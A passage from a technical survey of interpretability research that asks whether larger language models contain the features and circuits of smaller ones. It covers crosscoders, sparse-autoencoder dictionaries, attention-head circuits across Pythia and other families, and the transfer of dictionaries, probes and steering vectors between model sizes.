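Crosscoders can handle feature splitting better than pairing can. If the large model has split a broad feature into several narrow ones, a crosscoder can learn the narrow features and give them all the same direction in the small model. It would then label them all as shared, which is correct because the small model's feature is the sum of the large model's narrow ones.

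But the training objective favours shared features. Suppose a feature accounts for variance $v$ in each model that has it. A dictionary entry for a shared feature then removes $2v$ from the total error, while an entry for an exclusive feature removes only $v$. When entries are scarce, an exclusive feature must therefore account for twice as much variance in its model as a shared feature does in each model to get an entry. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, also writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, propose setting aside some entries for shared features and penalising their activity less. This makes the remaining, exclusive features easier to interpret.

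A different bias comes from the penalty that the original crosscoders used to keep most features inactive. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares this penalty with the one that an ordinary SAE would apply to both models' activations joined end to end:

$$f_i\big(\|d_i^{\,s}\|+\|d_i^{\,l}\|\big)\qquad\text{versus}\qquad f_i\sqrt{\|d_i^{\,s}\|^2+\|d_i^{\,l}\|^2}$$

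Suppose a feature's directions in the two models have lengths of 1 and 0.1. Shortening the second by 0.01 lowers the crosscoder's penalty by 0.01 times the feature's strength, but lowers an ordinary sparse autoencoder's penalty by only about 0.001 times that strength. The crosscoder therefore keeps pushing the shorter direction towards zero, which can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. Newer crosscoders avoid this penalty by using BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch.

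### Unequal sizes distort the labels

The relative decoder norm is also hard to interpret when models differ in size. If individual dimensions vary equally in both models, a model with ten times as many dimensions has activation vectors about $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times as long. A feature equally prominent in both then has a relative norm of $1/(1+3.2)\approx0.24$, so it appears to belong mainly to the large model.

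Rescaling both models' activations to the same average length removes this distortion but can introduce the opposite one. Suppose the small model has 100 equally strong, independent features and the large model has those 100 plus 300 more like them. After rescaling, each feature is half as long in the large model as in the small one, because the same total variance is divided among four times as many features. The relative norm of every shared feature is then $1/(1+0.5)\approx0.67$, which makes the small model's features look partly missing from the large model even though it has all of them.

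*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare several models and corrects its version of the score for width. Researchers would also have to check any cut-off on models whose shared features they already know.

### What existing crosscoders have found

There seems to be no published crosscoder trained on two sizes from the same model family. The closest studies compare models that differ in family, design or stage of training.

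In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen3. To counter the bias towards shared features, they divided the dictionary in advance into entries exclusive to each model and entries shared by both. In a simulation with known features, this version found more of the exclusive features than a standard crosscoder did, but usually also mislabelled more features as exclusive.

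In the comparison of models of unequal size, the 20-billion-parameter model had a feature that controls refusals over copyright, and the 8-billion-parameter model had one for alignment with the views of the Chinese Communist Party. The second feature would be a counterexample to the linear reading if the models differed only in size. But different companies trained them on different data, which is a much more likely explanation for the feature.

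Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the dictionary for exclusive features before training, so the number of exclusive features in this study is not evidence for or against the subset claim. The crosscoder will use those entries even if one model contains everything in the other. They report that most of the features labelled exclusive did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. A better test would be to train crosscoders with and without entries reserved for the small model. If the large model has all the small one's features, those entries should barely improve the reconstruction of the small model's activations, provided the shared part of the dictionary is large enough.

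Jiralerspong and Bricken also stress that when a feature is exclusive to one model, the other model lacks that representation but may still have the concept. Llama, for example, may have the concept of alignment with the Communist Party without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's. Crosscoder labels are therefore evidence about the linear and unit readings, but provide little evidence about the concept reading.

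Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared two five-layer models trained on the same text: a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and a mixture of experts, which uses only some of them. Both used the same number of parameters per token, so the mixture of experts had more in total. The crosscoder labelled 18,940 features as shared, 3,226 as exclusive to the dense model and 910 as exclusive to the mixture of experts.

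If size is measured by total parameters, these counts are evidence against the subset claim, since the smaller model has over three times as many exclusive features. However, Chaudhari and colleagues used a lenient cut-off. They counted a feature as exclusive to the dense model if its direction in the other model was less than 60% as long, so a feature could count as exclusive even if the other model still represented it with a direction half as long. By comparison, in Jiralerspong and Bricken's standard crosscoder, the 500 features most specific to Llama had directions in Qwen that were typically about 13% as long.

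The way Chaudhari and colleagues defined shared features may also have distorted the counts. They first tried a standard crosscoder and concluded that it overestimated sharing, because the two models' directions for many shared features had a cosine near zero. But separately trained models may use different axes, so even a truly shared feature could have unrelated directions in the two models. In the final version, the entries reserved for shared features had to use the same direction in both models. This constraint suits a model and its fine-tuned version better than two models trained from scratch.

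*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) provides some evidence for broad sharing. It translates the activations of models from the Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 families into a common space and trains a single SAE there. The study measured how much each model's loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations, relative to replacing them with zeros. On this measure, the shared SAE kept 94% to 99% of the benefit of a separate SAE for each model. This standard is lenient because zeros raise the loss so much. If zeros raised the loss by 10, a separate SAE by 0.5 and the shared one by 0.6, the shared SAE would score 99% despite raising the loss 20% more than the separate one. Features that only one model has could easily account for that difference.

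### Features that come and go during training

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied three models with about 1 billion parameters each, training crosscoders on different checkpoints of the same model. They estimated how much each feature contributed to choosing verbs that agree with their subjects, and divided its total effect among the checkpoints.

In Pythia 1B, some features mattered at only one stage of training. One that detects compound nouns, especially in scientific writing, had all its effect at the 4-billion-token checkpoint and none at the 1-billion and 286-billion-token checkpoints. A feature for the word part "man" had 52% of its effect at the first checkpoint, 1% at the second and 46% at the last. Comparing only the first two checkpoints would suggest that the model had permanently lost this feature.

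These scores measure a feature's effect on one task, and a feature can stop affecting the task while the model still represents it. The results therefore bear more on the circuit reading. They also show that further training can change which features a model relies on, so a large model that has trained for longer than a small one may differ from it because of the extra training alone.

### Dictionaries for the same model disagree

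Even a perfect matching procedure would be limited by the SAEs themselves. Lan and colleagues cite 2025 work by Paulo and Belrose and by Leask and colleagues, who found that a notable share of features appear in only one SAE. If two SAEs trained on the same activations of the same model have different features, the difference cannot come from the model.

Lan and colleagues found the same thing when they trained two SAEs on Pythia 70M with different seeds. SVCCA between matching layers averaged 0.38, whereas an SAE compared with itself scores 1. The 0.38 average is well below the 0.70 they found between Gemma-2 2B and 9B, even though the seed comparison used only one model.

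The amount of training seems to strongly affect how many features match. Lan and colleagues trained their own SAEs on 100 million tokens, while the ready-made SAEs for the Pythia models were trained on 8.2 billion. When they compared two of their own SAEs for Pythia 70M, with 16,000 and 32,000 features, only 3.5% of feature pairs passed the filters on average. Between the ready-made SAEs for Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M, 10% to 30% usually passed, even though the two SAEs were for different models.

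Different seeds don't always produce such different dictionaries. Lan and colleagues compared two SAEs trained with different seeds on a one-layer model of children's stories. Each feature had its own best match in the other SAE, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9. SAEs may agree more easily on a model this simple. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a few extremely large activation values also affect measured agreement. Its main comparisons at additional layers average over all 20 ordered pairs of five seeds, which gives a more reliable baseline than a single pair.

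### Dictionary size looks like model size

A larger dictionary can add new features and split old ones even when the model stays the same, and a larger model might also do both. If researchers increase the size of the model and the dictionary together, they cannot tell which change produced the new features or the splits.

Researchers disagree about how serious the splitting is. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that models have indivisible features and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common in the training data. If so, many features in a small dictionary should recur in all larger ones, and a large enough dictionary should contain both a broad feature and its narrower versions. They found both patterns in SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two large embedding models (models that turn a text into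 a single vector). If the same is true of language models that generate text, splitting is less of an obstacle, because the broad feature can still be matched.

Giving both models dictionaries of the same size, as Lan and colleagues did for Gemma-2 2B and 9B, doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose each dictionary recovers its model's 8,000 most common features. If 2,000 of the large model's 8,000 are new, its dictionary has room for only 6,000 of the small model's. The other 2,000 would seem to be missing from the large model, although it still has them.

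*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 features each on ten models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and learned how long each feature's activity tends to last over successive tokens. The median duration rose with model size, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The study suggests that larger models may devote more features to long contexts. But an SAE of fixed size probably covers a smaller proportion of a larger model's features, so the rise could partly reflect which features the SAE captures.

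### From 433 features to 14,022

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, report one of the most striking increases with model size. For each token, their SAE uses the layer that matters most for predicting the next token. They found 433 interpretable features in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 14,022 in one with 8 billion, and concluded that larger models really do contain more separable factors. But the dictionary and the number of features allowed to be active at once also grew:

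| Model | Dictionary size | Active per token | Features counted | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7,168 | 32 | 433 | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16,384 | 64 | 5,319 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28,672 | 128 | 13,229 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 | 128 | 14,022 | 43% |

The smallest and largest models also come from different families. Within the Llama family, the count rose by a factor of 2.6 while the dictionary doubled, so the larger dictionary could account for most of the increase. The Qwen increase is much too large to explain this way, since the count rose about thirtyfold while the dictionary quadrupled.

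The counting rule may explain much of the rest. Zeng and colleagues counted a feature only if its strength exceeded 15 in at least four contexts. They also rescaled each activation vector to a length equal to the square root of its number of dimensions, which is about 30 for the smallest model and 64 for the largest. If dictionary directions have a length of 1, as is usual, a feature that contributes 10% of a vector's squared length has a strength of about 9.5 in the smallest model and 20 in the largest, so it would count only in the largest. In the smallest model, 99.9% of dictionary features fired at least once, so thousands of features were active but didn't pass the threshold.

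For Llama 3.2 1B, the feature count varied by only about 1% between three training seeds, but the three dictionaries may still have contained different features. The count also depends on the method, since a standard SAE at a single layer of the same model yielded 2,916 features instead of 5,319. Even a fair count would show only that the larger model has more features, not that those features include the smaller model's.

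### Features shared between languages

A larger model might also merge features. Suppose a small model has one feature for largeness in English text and another for largeness in French text, while a large model has one feature for largeness in any language and another for French text. If largeness is rare and appears equally often in both languages, each of the small model's features correlates with the general largeness feature at about 0.71. Both would match best with that feature, so a one-to-one filter would discard them.

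The large model still makes every distinction the small one does, so the concept reading holds. The unit and linear readings fail because the small model's French feature is active only when the text is French and the idea is present, and a linear combination of the two large-model features captures only about half its variance.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that a larger model had a higher proportion of features shared between languages than a smaller one. This could happen if the larger model merged language-specific features into shared ones, or if it only added shared features. For example, if a small model has 100 language-specific features and 10 shared ones, 9% of its features are shared. If a larger model keeps all 110 and adds 40 shared ones, the proportion rises to 33%. The proportion also depends on the dictionary's size, because a larger dictionary may split a general feature by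 language.

Bayazit and colleagues found that as individual models trained, features for particular tokens and languages gradually gave way to more general ones, which suggests that the specific features may have merged. To find out whether size has the same effect, researchers would need to check whether each of the small model's language-specific features is still present in the large model.

### Controls for a comparison across sizes

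To test the subset claim, researchers would have to start from the small model's features and count those with no good match, instead of discarding them. They could still leave out uninterpretable features, but they would need to decide which ones before looking at the large model.

The count then needs several baselines. Suppose 70% of a small model's features have a match in a second SAE trained on the same model, 55% in an SAE trained on a copy of that model trained from a different seed, and 50% in an SAE trained on the large model. Of the 50% with no match in the large model, 30 percentage points would be due to differences between SAEs and 15 to the small model's seed, leaving at most 5 due to size. All the SAEs would need similar amounts of training and similar reconstruction quality, and each comparison would need several seeds.

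Researchers should vary dictionary size separately from model size. If more of the small model's features have matches as the large model's dictionary grows, the smaller dictionaries probably missed those matches. Researchers should also predict each small-model feature from all the large model's dictionary features together, so that a feature that splits cleanly into several isn't counted as missing, and test these predictions on new text.

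An even better test would predict the small model's features directly from the large model's activations, without using the large model's SAE. A linear prediction would test the linear reading without depending on how a second dictionary divides the space. Adding a ReLU would allow for features stored in opposite directions, and using activations from several of the large model's layers would allow for features computed at a different depth.

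Matching rare features requires far more text than most of these studies used. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 will fire about 1,000 times in 100 million tokens. If a feature still has no match, researchers could write or select passages that activate it in the small model and check whether the large model's activations distinguish these passages from similar ones.

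## Whether larger models use the same circuits

To test whether larger models use the same circuits, researchers have to work out how a small model does a task and check whether a larger model does it the same way. "The same way" could mean the same sequence of steps, the same types of component, or an exact counterpart for every component.

### How researchers find and test a circuit

Researchers who study circuits usually divide a transformer into attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which are its layers of neurons. Each component can influence any later one through the residual stream. These connections are the edges of a large graph, and a circuit is a small part of it.

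*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure its preference by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

They also need a corrupted input that reverses the answer, such as the same sentence with Mary giving the drink. They run the model on the original sentence but replace the signal along one edge with the signal from the corrupted run. If the logit difference falls, the edge matters. A circuit is faithful if the model still gives "Mary" the higher logit when every edge outside the circuit carries corrupted signals.

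The circuit involves several types of attention head:

- Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises its probability.
- S-inhibition heads pass this information to the end of the sentence, which steers later heads away from John, the subject.
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it into the prediction.
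- Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of earlier words that the model already strongly predicts. In GPT-2 small they lower the correct name and so hurt performance, but in the Pythia models they lower the wrong name and help.

### Four tasks in Pythia models of different sizes

The main study of circuits across model sizes is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues. They looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training, and measured behaviour in models with up to 12 billion. They used four tasks: indirect object identification, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject.

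Testing every edge separately would have taken too long, so the researchers estimated each edge's effect from gradients. They then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. For example, if the full model had a logit difference of 4, the circuit had to reach at least 3.2.

The same types of head appeared at similar points in training regardless of model size. Most models' induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion. Tigges and colleagues see this as support for the common order of learning in the quantization model.

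Individual heads were less stable. One head in Pythia 160M became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion. The same model's main successor head, which raises the probability of the next item in a series such as the days of the week, lost that function late in training while another head took over. The model's performance barely changed because other heads compensated.

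To check whether the steps stayed the same, the researchers measured how much of each step's effect came from heads of the expected type. For instance, they divided the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers by that of all earlier heads. These shares were generally above 50% in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the heads that directly determine the answer. Pythia 70M never learned the task.

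This is direct evidence for the circuit reading, since the steps of a small model's circuit recur in models up to 17 times as large. But a share of 50% leaves half of a step's effect unexplained, and the test for the earliest step was lenient because it accepted any head with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score. The circuits also differed somewhat between sizes, since Pythia 160M's had no duplicate-token heads and the larger models' did.

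Larger models had circuits with more components, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across tasks. According to Tigges and colleagues, the larger models had more heads performing the same function, rather than more specialised heads.

All models except the smallest ended up about equally good at these tasks, so a new method would have improved a larger model's performance little. A harder test would use tasks that small models do badly, where replacing a crude method could improve performance more. The larger OLMo-2 models seem to have replaced a crude method when they began to compare countries by area instead of by their order in the question. Tigges and colleagues also expect that complex tasks may show different trends because they allow more solutions.

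### Other model families

Circuits appear to vary more outside Pythia. "Interpretability in the Wild", which described the original GPT-2 small circuit, includes a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium. As in the small model, a few heads directly influenced the answer, but some did not attend to the two names, which suggests that they work in a more complicated way than name movers.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia with Qwen2.5 by removing heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until 80% of performance was gone:

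| Model | Heads removed, indirect objects | Layer of top head, indirect objects | Heads removed, repeated sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | 8 | more than 20 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 12 | 22 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 16 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 23 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Venkatesh concludes that architecture affects how concentrated a circuit is more than size does. The Qwen models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the signals that determine where they attend and what they copy. However, the counts may not be comparable, because removing one shared set of signals disrupts every head that uses it, which is seven heads in Qwen2.5 7B. The six removals could therefore have affected up to 42 heads, more than the 28 in Pythia 6.9B. The two families also differ in their training data.

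In Qwen, the most important head is in the last layer of the smallest model but in the first layer of the two larger ones. A first-layer head cannot be performing the last step of the circuit, because its input is only the separate tokens. In the two larger models, removing all the heads in this layer also reduced accuracy at recalling facts by more than 90%, although that task doesn't require tracking names. The first layer probably does general work that many tasks depend on, so these results don't show that the larger models identify indirect objects differently.

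*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) finds that three models with about 1 billion parameters but different designs use different circuits for tasks that combine simpler operations. Its companion study finds that the circuits for the simpler operations, such as induction, formed within the first 2% of training in all three. If the differences persist in models with 70 billion parameters or more, each such model would need its own analysis.

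### Induction heads recur, but their role changes

Induction heads have been found in a wider range of model sizes than any other part of the indirect-object circuit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* covers 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. It defines an induction head as one that, when a random sequence of tokens repeats, attends to the token that followed the current token the first time and raises that token's probability.

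Ordinary transformers with at least two layers developed induction heads early in training, and at the same time became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small models, removing these heads greatly reduced this ability. Complete removal experiments were not feasible on the large models, so the evidence there is mainly correlational. Models with more than 16 layers also had a few heads that attended to the expected token but lowered its probability, a type of head that smaller models seem to lack.

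Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that the importance of induction heads depends on the task and the model's size. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives ten examples of a task and then a new case. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate. Adding these outputs to the model's activations can make it do the task even when the answers in the prompt's examples are shuffled and therefore uninformative.

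In the smallest model, removing induction heads and removing function-vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed in place. Removing function-vector heads still did substantial damage.

The protected group was the top 2% of heads, which is about 20 heads in Pythia 6.9B but only one in Pythia 70M. Some of the induction heads that Yin and Steinhardt removed from the small model could therefore also have acted as function-vector heads, which would exaggerate the change with size. But the gap between the two types of head also widened with size when no heads were protected, so this overlap is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

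The larger models had induction heads with scores similar to those in smaller models. These heads still mattered more than function-vector heads for predicting later tokens in ordinary text, at least in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank with size. A researcher who had studied only the smallest model would have correctly predicted that larger models have induction heads, but would have overestimated how much these heads matter for few-shot learning.

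A similar change happens during training. Many function-vector heads in the Pythia models began as induction heads and gradually lost that function, while Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. From this, they conjecture that larger models may build a more abstract method out of a simpler one.

### Multiple choice and arithmetic

Larger models can also have circuits for tasks that smaller ones cannot do. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The smaller versions also failed to pick the letter next to a given word, an artificial task that required no knowledge.

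Lieberum and colleagues found that 32 attention heads and 13 MLP blocks accounted for 80% of the direct positive effects on the correct letter. Some earlier heads gather information from the text of the correct answer. "Correct letter" heads use it to attend to the matching label and copy it. These heads seem to rely partly on a general feature for an item's place in a list, and partly on the specific letters A to D. When the labels were random capital letters, a simplified version of the heads' attention recovered only a third to a half of the usual improvement in loss.

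This circuit is an addition, so it is compatible with the subset claim, but it may not depend on model size. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller versions failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, not because the task is difficult. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) supports this, since all of its models had 2 to 4 billion parameters and did better than chance on multiple-choice tasks. Researchers could check whether these small models have correct-letter heads too.

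Larger models may well do arithmetic differently from smaller ones, because a model can answer some sums from memorised patterns but needs a general procedure for others. However, researchers have not settled on a small-model circuit to use for comparison. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), some studies have found that language models do arithmetic with rules of thumb, while others have found structured pathways that handle digits separately. Until researchers apply the same method to several sizes of one model, it will be hard to tell whether these findings differ because of the models or the research methods.

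### Different circuits that compute the same thing

Two circuits with different components may still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues showed this within single models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). They gave five Pythia models five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again. Each model had to produce the target.

For each model, they searched for circuits with five sets of words that differed in how common the words were, and repeated each search three times with new words. The search removed edges one by one whenever this changed the model's output by less than a threshold. The last column of the table gives the approximate share of edges that two circuits have in common when both searches used equally common words:

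| Model | Edges in the whole model | Edges in the circuit | Shared by two searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 1,324 | about 410 | 89% |
| Pythia 160M | 11,467 | about 1,400 | 74% |
| Pythia 410M | 80,581 | about 3,500 | 62% |
| Pythia 1B | 10,009 | about 900 | 65% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 80,581 | about 2,300 | 56% |

Circuits for rare and common words differed slightly more than this. Yet the edges that appeared for only one set of words improved results on the other sets by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In every model except the smallest, the edges that appeared for most sets were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuit's accuracy. These edges included nearly all of the known copying mechanism, in which one attention head records the previous token and an induction head uses that record.

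Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a search finds one of many equivalent circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules that used different components, and the tests distinguished the two.

Circuit comparisons between sizes therefore need a same-model baseline too, and for Pythia 1.4B that baseline is only about 56%. In the table, circuit size and repeatability also seem to depend more on the number of layers and heads than on the number of parameters. Pythia 1B has fewer layers and heads than Pythia 410M, and its circuit is smaller and more repeatable. These circuit sizes are rough, because the researchers chose a different threshold for each model, and moving to a neighbouring threshold changed the size by a factor of two or three.

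The results also depend on the design of the task. Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in Pythia 160M when the test sequences repeated a single token. With five repeated words, the same model produced the target at least 92.9% of the time.

Within one model, researchers can test whether two circuits are equivalent by running each on the other's inputs. They cannot do this directly with models of different sizes, because an edge in one model has no obvious counterpart in the other. They could use a stitch to pass signals from one model's circuit into the other's, but the result would also depend on the quality of the stitch.

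### Why the level of description matters

Circuits can look nearly identical or almost completely different depending on whether researchers describe them as sets of whole components or single neurons. Li and Subramani tested this in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions. For each of 1,000 inputs per task, they selected the 10% of units with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They defined a task's circuit as the units selected for at least half of the inputs, and measured reuse as the average share of an input's selected units that belonged to this circuit.

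Median reuse was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were single neurons. A second method of estimating effects gave 78.4% and 4.5%, respectively.

The same computation can show high reuse among MLP blocks and low reuse among neurons. Suppose an MLP block has 10,000 neurons, and the model uses a different random tenth of them for each input. The block appears in the circuit for every input, so its reuse is perfect. Each neuron appears for only about 10% of inputs, too few to be included in the task's circuit, so reuse among neurons is zero.

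Comparing models of different sizes would have the same problem. Two models could look alike when compared block by block, even if they used unrelated features inside those blocks. They would look different when compared neuron by neuron, even if they used the same method, because the important neurons change from one input to the next within a single model.

Sharing whole components is also weak evidence that two circuits do the same thing, because circuits for different tasks share them too. Merullo and colleagues found in 2024 that 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 medium's circuit for indirect objects also appeared in its circuit for naming the colours of objects. They took this as evidence of a shared algorithm. But Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions. With their main method, removing another task's components lowered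 accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points less than removing the task's own. The difference was 29.4 points when they used neurons instead of whole components.

Much of this overlap seems to come from general-purpose components. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Addition was a partial exception, since the components in its circuit but not in another task's were responsible for 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

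The method used to find a circuit can affect which components it includes more than the task does. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuits found by two methods for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while circuits found by one method for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Comparing a small model's circuit with a large model's circuit found by a different method would therefore reveal little about the effect of model size.

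### Which levels of the circuit reading have support

The claim that larger models use the same circuits as smaller ones has the most support at the level of the algorithm, for simple tasks that small models already do well. The evidence from interventions covers Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters for indirect object identification, and up to 1.4 billion for copying repeated sequences. The evidence is weaker for the other three tasks in the study by Tigges and colleagues, because they did not check the sequence of steps at each size. In few-shot learning, the balance between two mechanisms shifts with model size, and researchers have not agreed on a mechanism for arithmetic.

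The same types of component recur across a wider range of model sizes. Induction heads, for example, appear in models with up to 13 billion parameters. But finding the same type of head in a larger model does not show that the model depends on it for the same tasks.

Little evidence suggests that the components of small models have exact counterparts in larger ones, even among attention heads. Heads take over one another's functions while a single model trains, and larger models tend to have more heads of each type, so one head in a small model may correspond to several in a large one. Comparing dictionary features instead of heads or neurons may not help much, since Li and Subramani found that circuits made of these features in Gemma 2 2B were only slightly more consistent across inputs than circuits made of neurons.

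## Using small-model findings on larger models

If the subset claim is true, tools built on a small model should work on a larger one. Researchers have tried transferring sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour). A successful transfer can show that a known feature still works in the larger model, but not how much of the larger model such features explain.

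### Moving a dictionary through two maps

Chen and colleagues used their two linear maps to turn a small model's SAE into one for a large model, applying the down map to the large model's activations $l$ before the SAE and the up map to its output. Substituting $P_\downarrow l + b_\downarrow$ into the encoder gives

$$f_i(l) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((P_\downarrow^\top w_i)\cdot l + w_i\cdot(b_\downarrow - b) + c_i\big)$$

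and applying the up map to the decoder gives

$$\hat l = (P_\uparrow b + b_\uparrow) + \sum_i f_i(l)\,P_\uparrow d_i$$

These equations have the form of an ordinary SAE for the large model. Each feature reads along the direction $P_\downarrow^\top w_i$ and writes along $P_\uparrow d_i$, and the remaining terms are constants. Chen and colleagues compared each transferred SAE with the original. The rise in loss is how much worse a model predicts the next token when it continues from the SAE's reconstruction:

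| Pair | Unexplained variance, original on small model | Unexplained variance, transferred to large model | Rise in loss, original | Rise in loss, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 17% | 52% | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 11% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 21% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The transferred SAEs explain roughly half of the large models' variance or a little more, but the large models still lose their advantage over the small ones. With a transferred SAE, GPT-2 medium's loss rises from 2.77 to about 3.73, which is higher than GPT-2 small's loss of 3.07 on its own. The large model also has a higher loss than the small one in the other two pairs.

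### The limit set by the small model's width

Chen and colleagues give a partial explanation. Every direction that a transferred SAE writes along is an output of the matrix $P_\uparrow$, which has only as many inputs as the small model has dimensions. These directions therefore span a subspace with no more dimensions than the small model, however many features the dictionary has. The same limit applies to the directions the SAE reads along. Gemma-2 2B has 2,304 dimensions and Gemma-2 9B has 3,584, so an SAE transferred from the 2B model to the 9B model misses at least 1,280 of the larger model's dimensions, or 36%, and cannot detect a feature that lies entirely outside the subspace it reads from.

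This limit affects what the large model has added, so a poor score caused by it would not be evidence against the subset claim. It also seems to explain only a small part of the poor scores. Mapping the large model's activations into the small model's space and back imposes the same limit, but without an SAE it raised the loss by only 0.15 for Pythia, 0.04 for GPT-2 and 0.30 for Gemma. Most of the error therefore arises when the small model's SAE reconstructs the mapped activations. The SAE works well on the small model's own activations, so the mapped ones must differ from them in ways that impair reconstruction, perhaps because they mix in information from features that only the large model has.

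### A head start for training

Researchers can also train the transferred SAE further on the large model. For Pythia 160M, this reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than starting from random values, even including the computation for the maps. The estimate assumes that the small model's SAE already exists. Training that SAE takes about two thirds as much computation as training the larger model's SAE from scratch, so the method saves computation only if researchers want SAEs for both models anyway.

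During this training, the features' directions changed less than when training started from random values. Chen and colleagues conclude that the transfer puts features close to their final positions. The result is weaker evidence for the subset claim than it seems, because different dictionaries can fit the same activations about equally well. An SAE that starts with the small model's features may keep them even if training from scratch would have produced different ones. Comparing it with several SAEs trained from scratch would show how many of the inherited features also appear without the transfer.

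### Probes and language vectors

Single directions transferred better than whole dictionaries. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia 70M, then tested them on Pythia 160M activations that the down map had converted to the smaller model's space. Across eight yes-or-no classification tasks, probes that used the whole activation vector were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Probes that used only a few dictionary features beat a random-feature baseline on most tasks, but they recognised code and languages poorly until the researchers retrained them.

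For steering, they computed a vector for each of 20 European languages from the difference between average activations on that language and on English. They then measured how often the model answered in that language without an instruction to do so. Without steering, this almost never happened. The table shows some of the results:

| Language | Gemma 2B, own vector | Gemma 9B, own vector | Gemma 9B, vector from 2B |
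|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 55% | 0% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Vectors from the small model produced the intended language more than half the time for six languages and at most 4% of the time for twelve. For five of those twelve, including Latvian, the large model's own vector also failed, so these cases are weak evidence about transfer. For French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the transferred vectors worked far better than the large model's own. The large model's own vector is therefore an unreliable baseline.

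Both models have a direction that makes them answer in Greek, but the map doesn't take one direction to the other. Chen and colleagues found that vectors transferred better for languages that were more common in the web text they used to train the maps, so there may have been too little Greek to learn the mapping from. Vectors for instructions about the format of an answer also transferred poorly, and Chen and colleagues suspect a similar cause, because the maps were never trained on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

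### Why the map's training text matters

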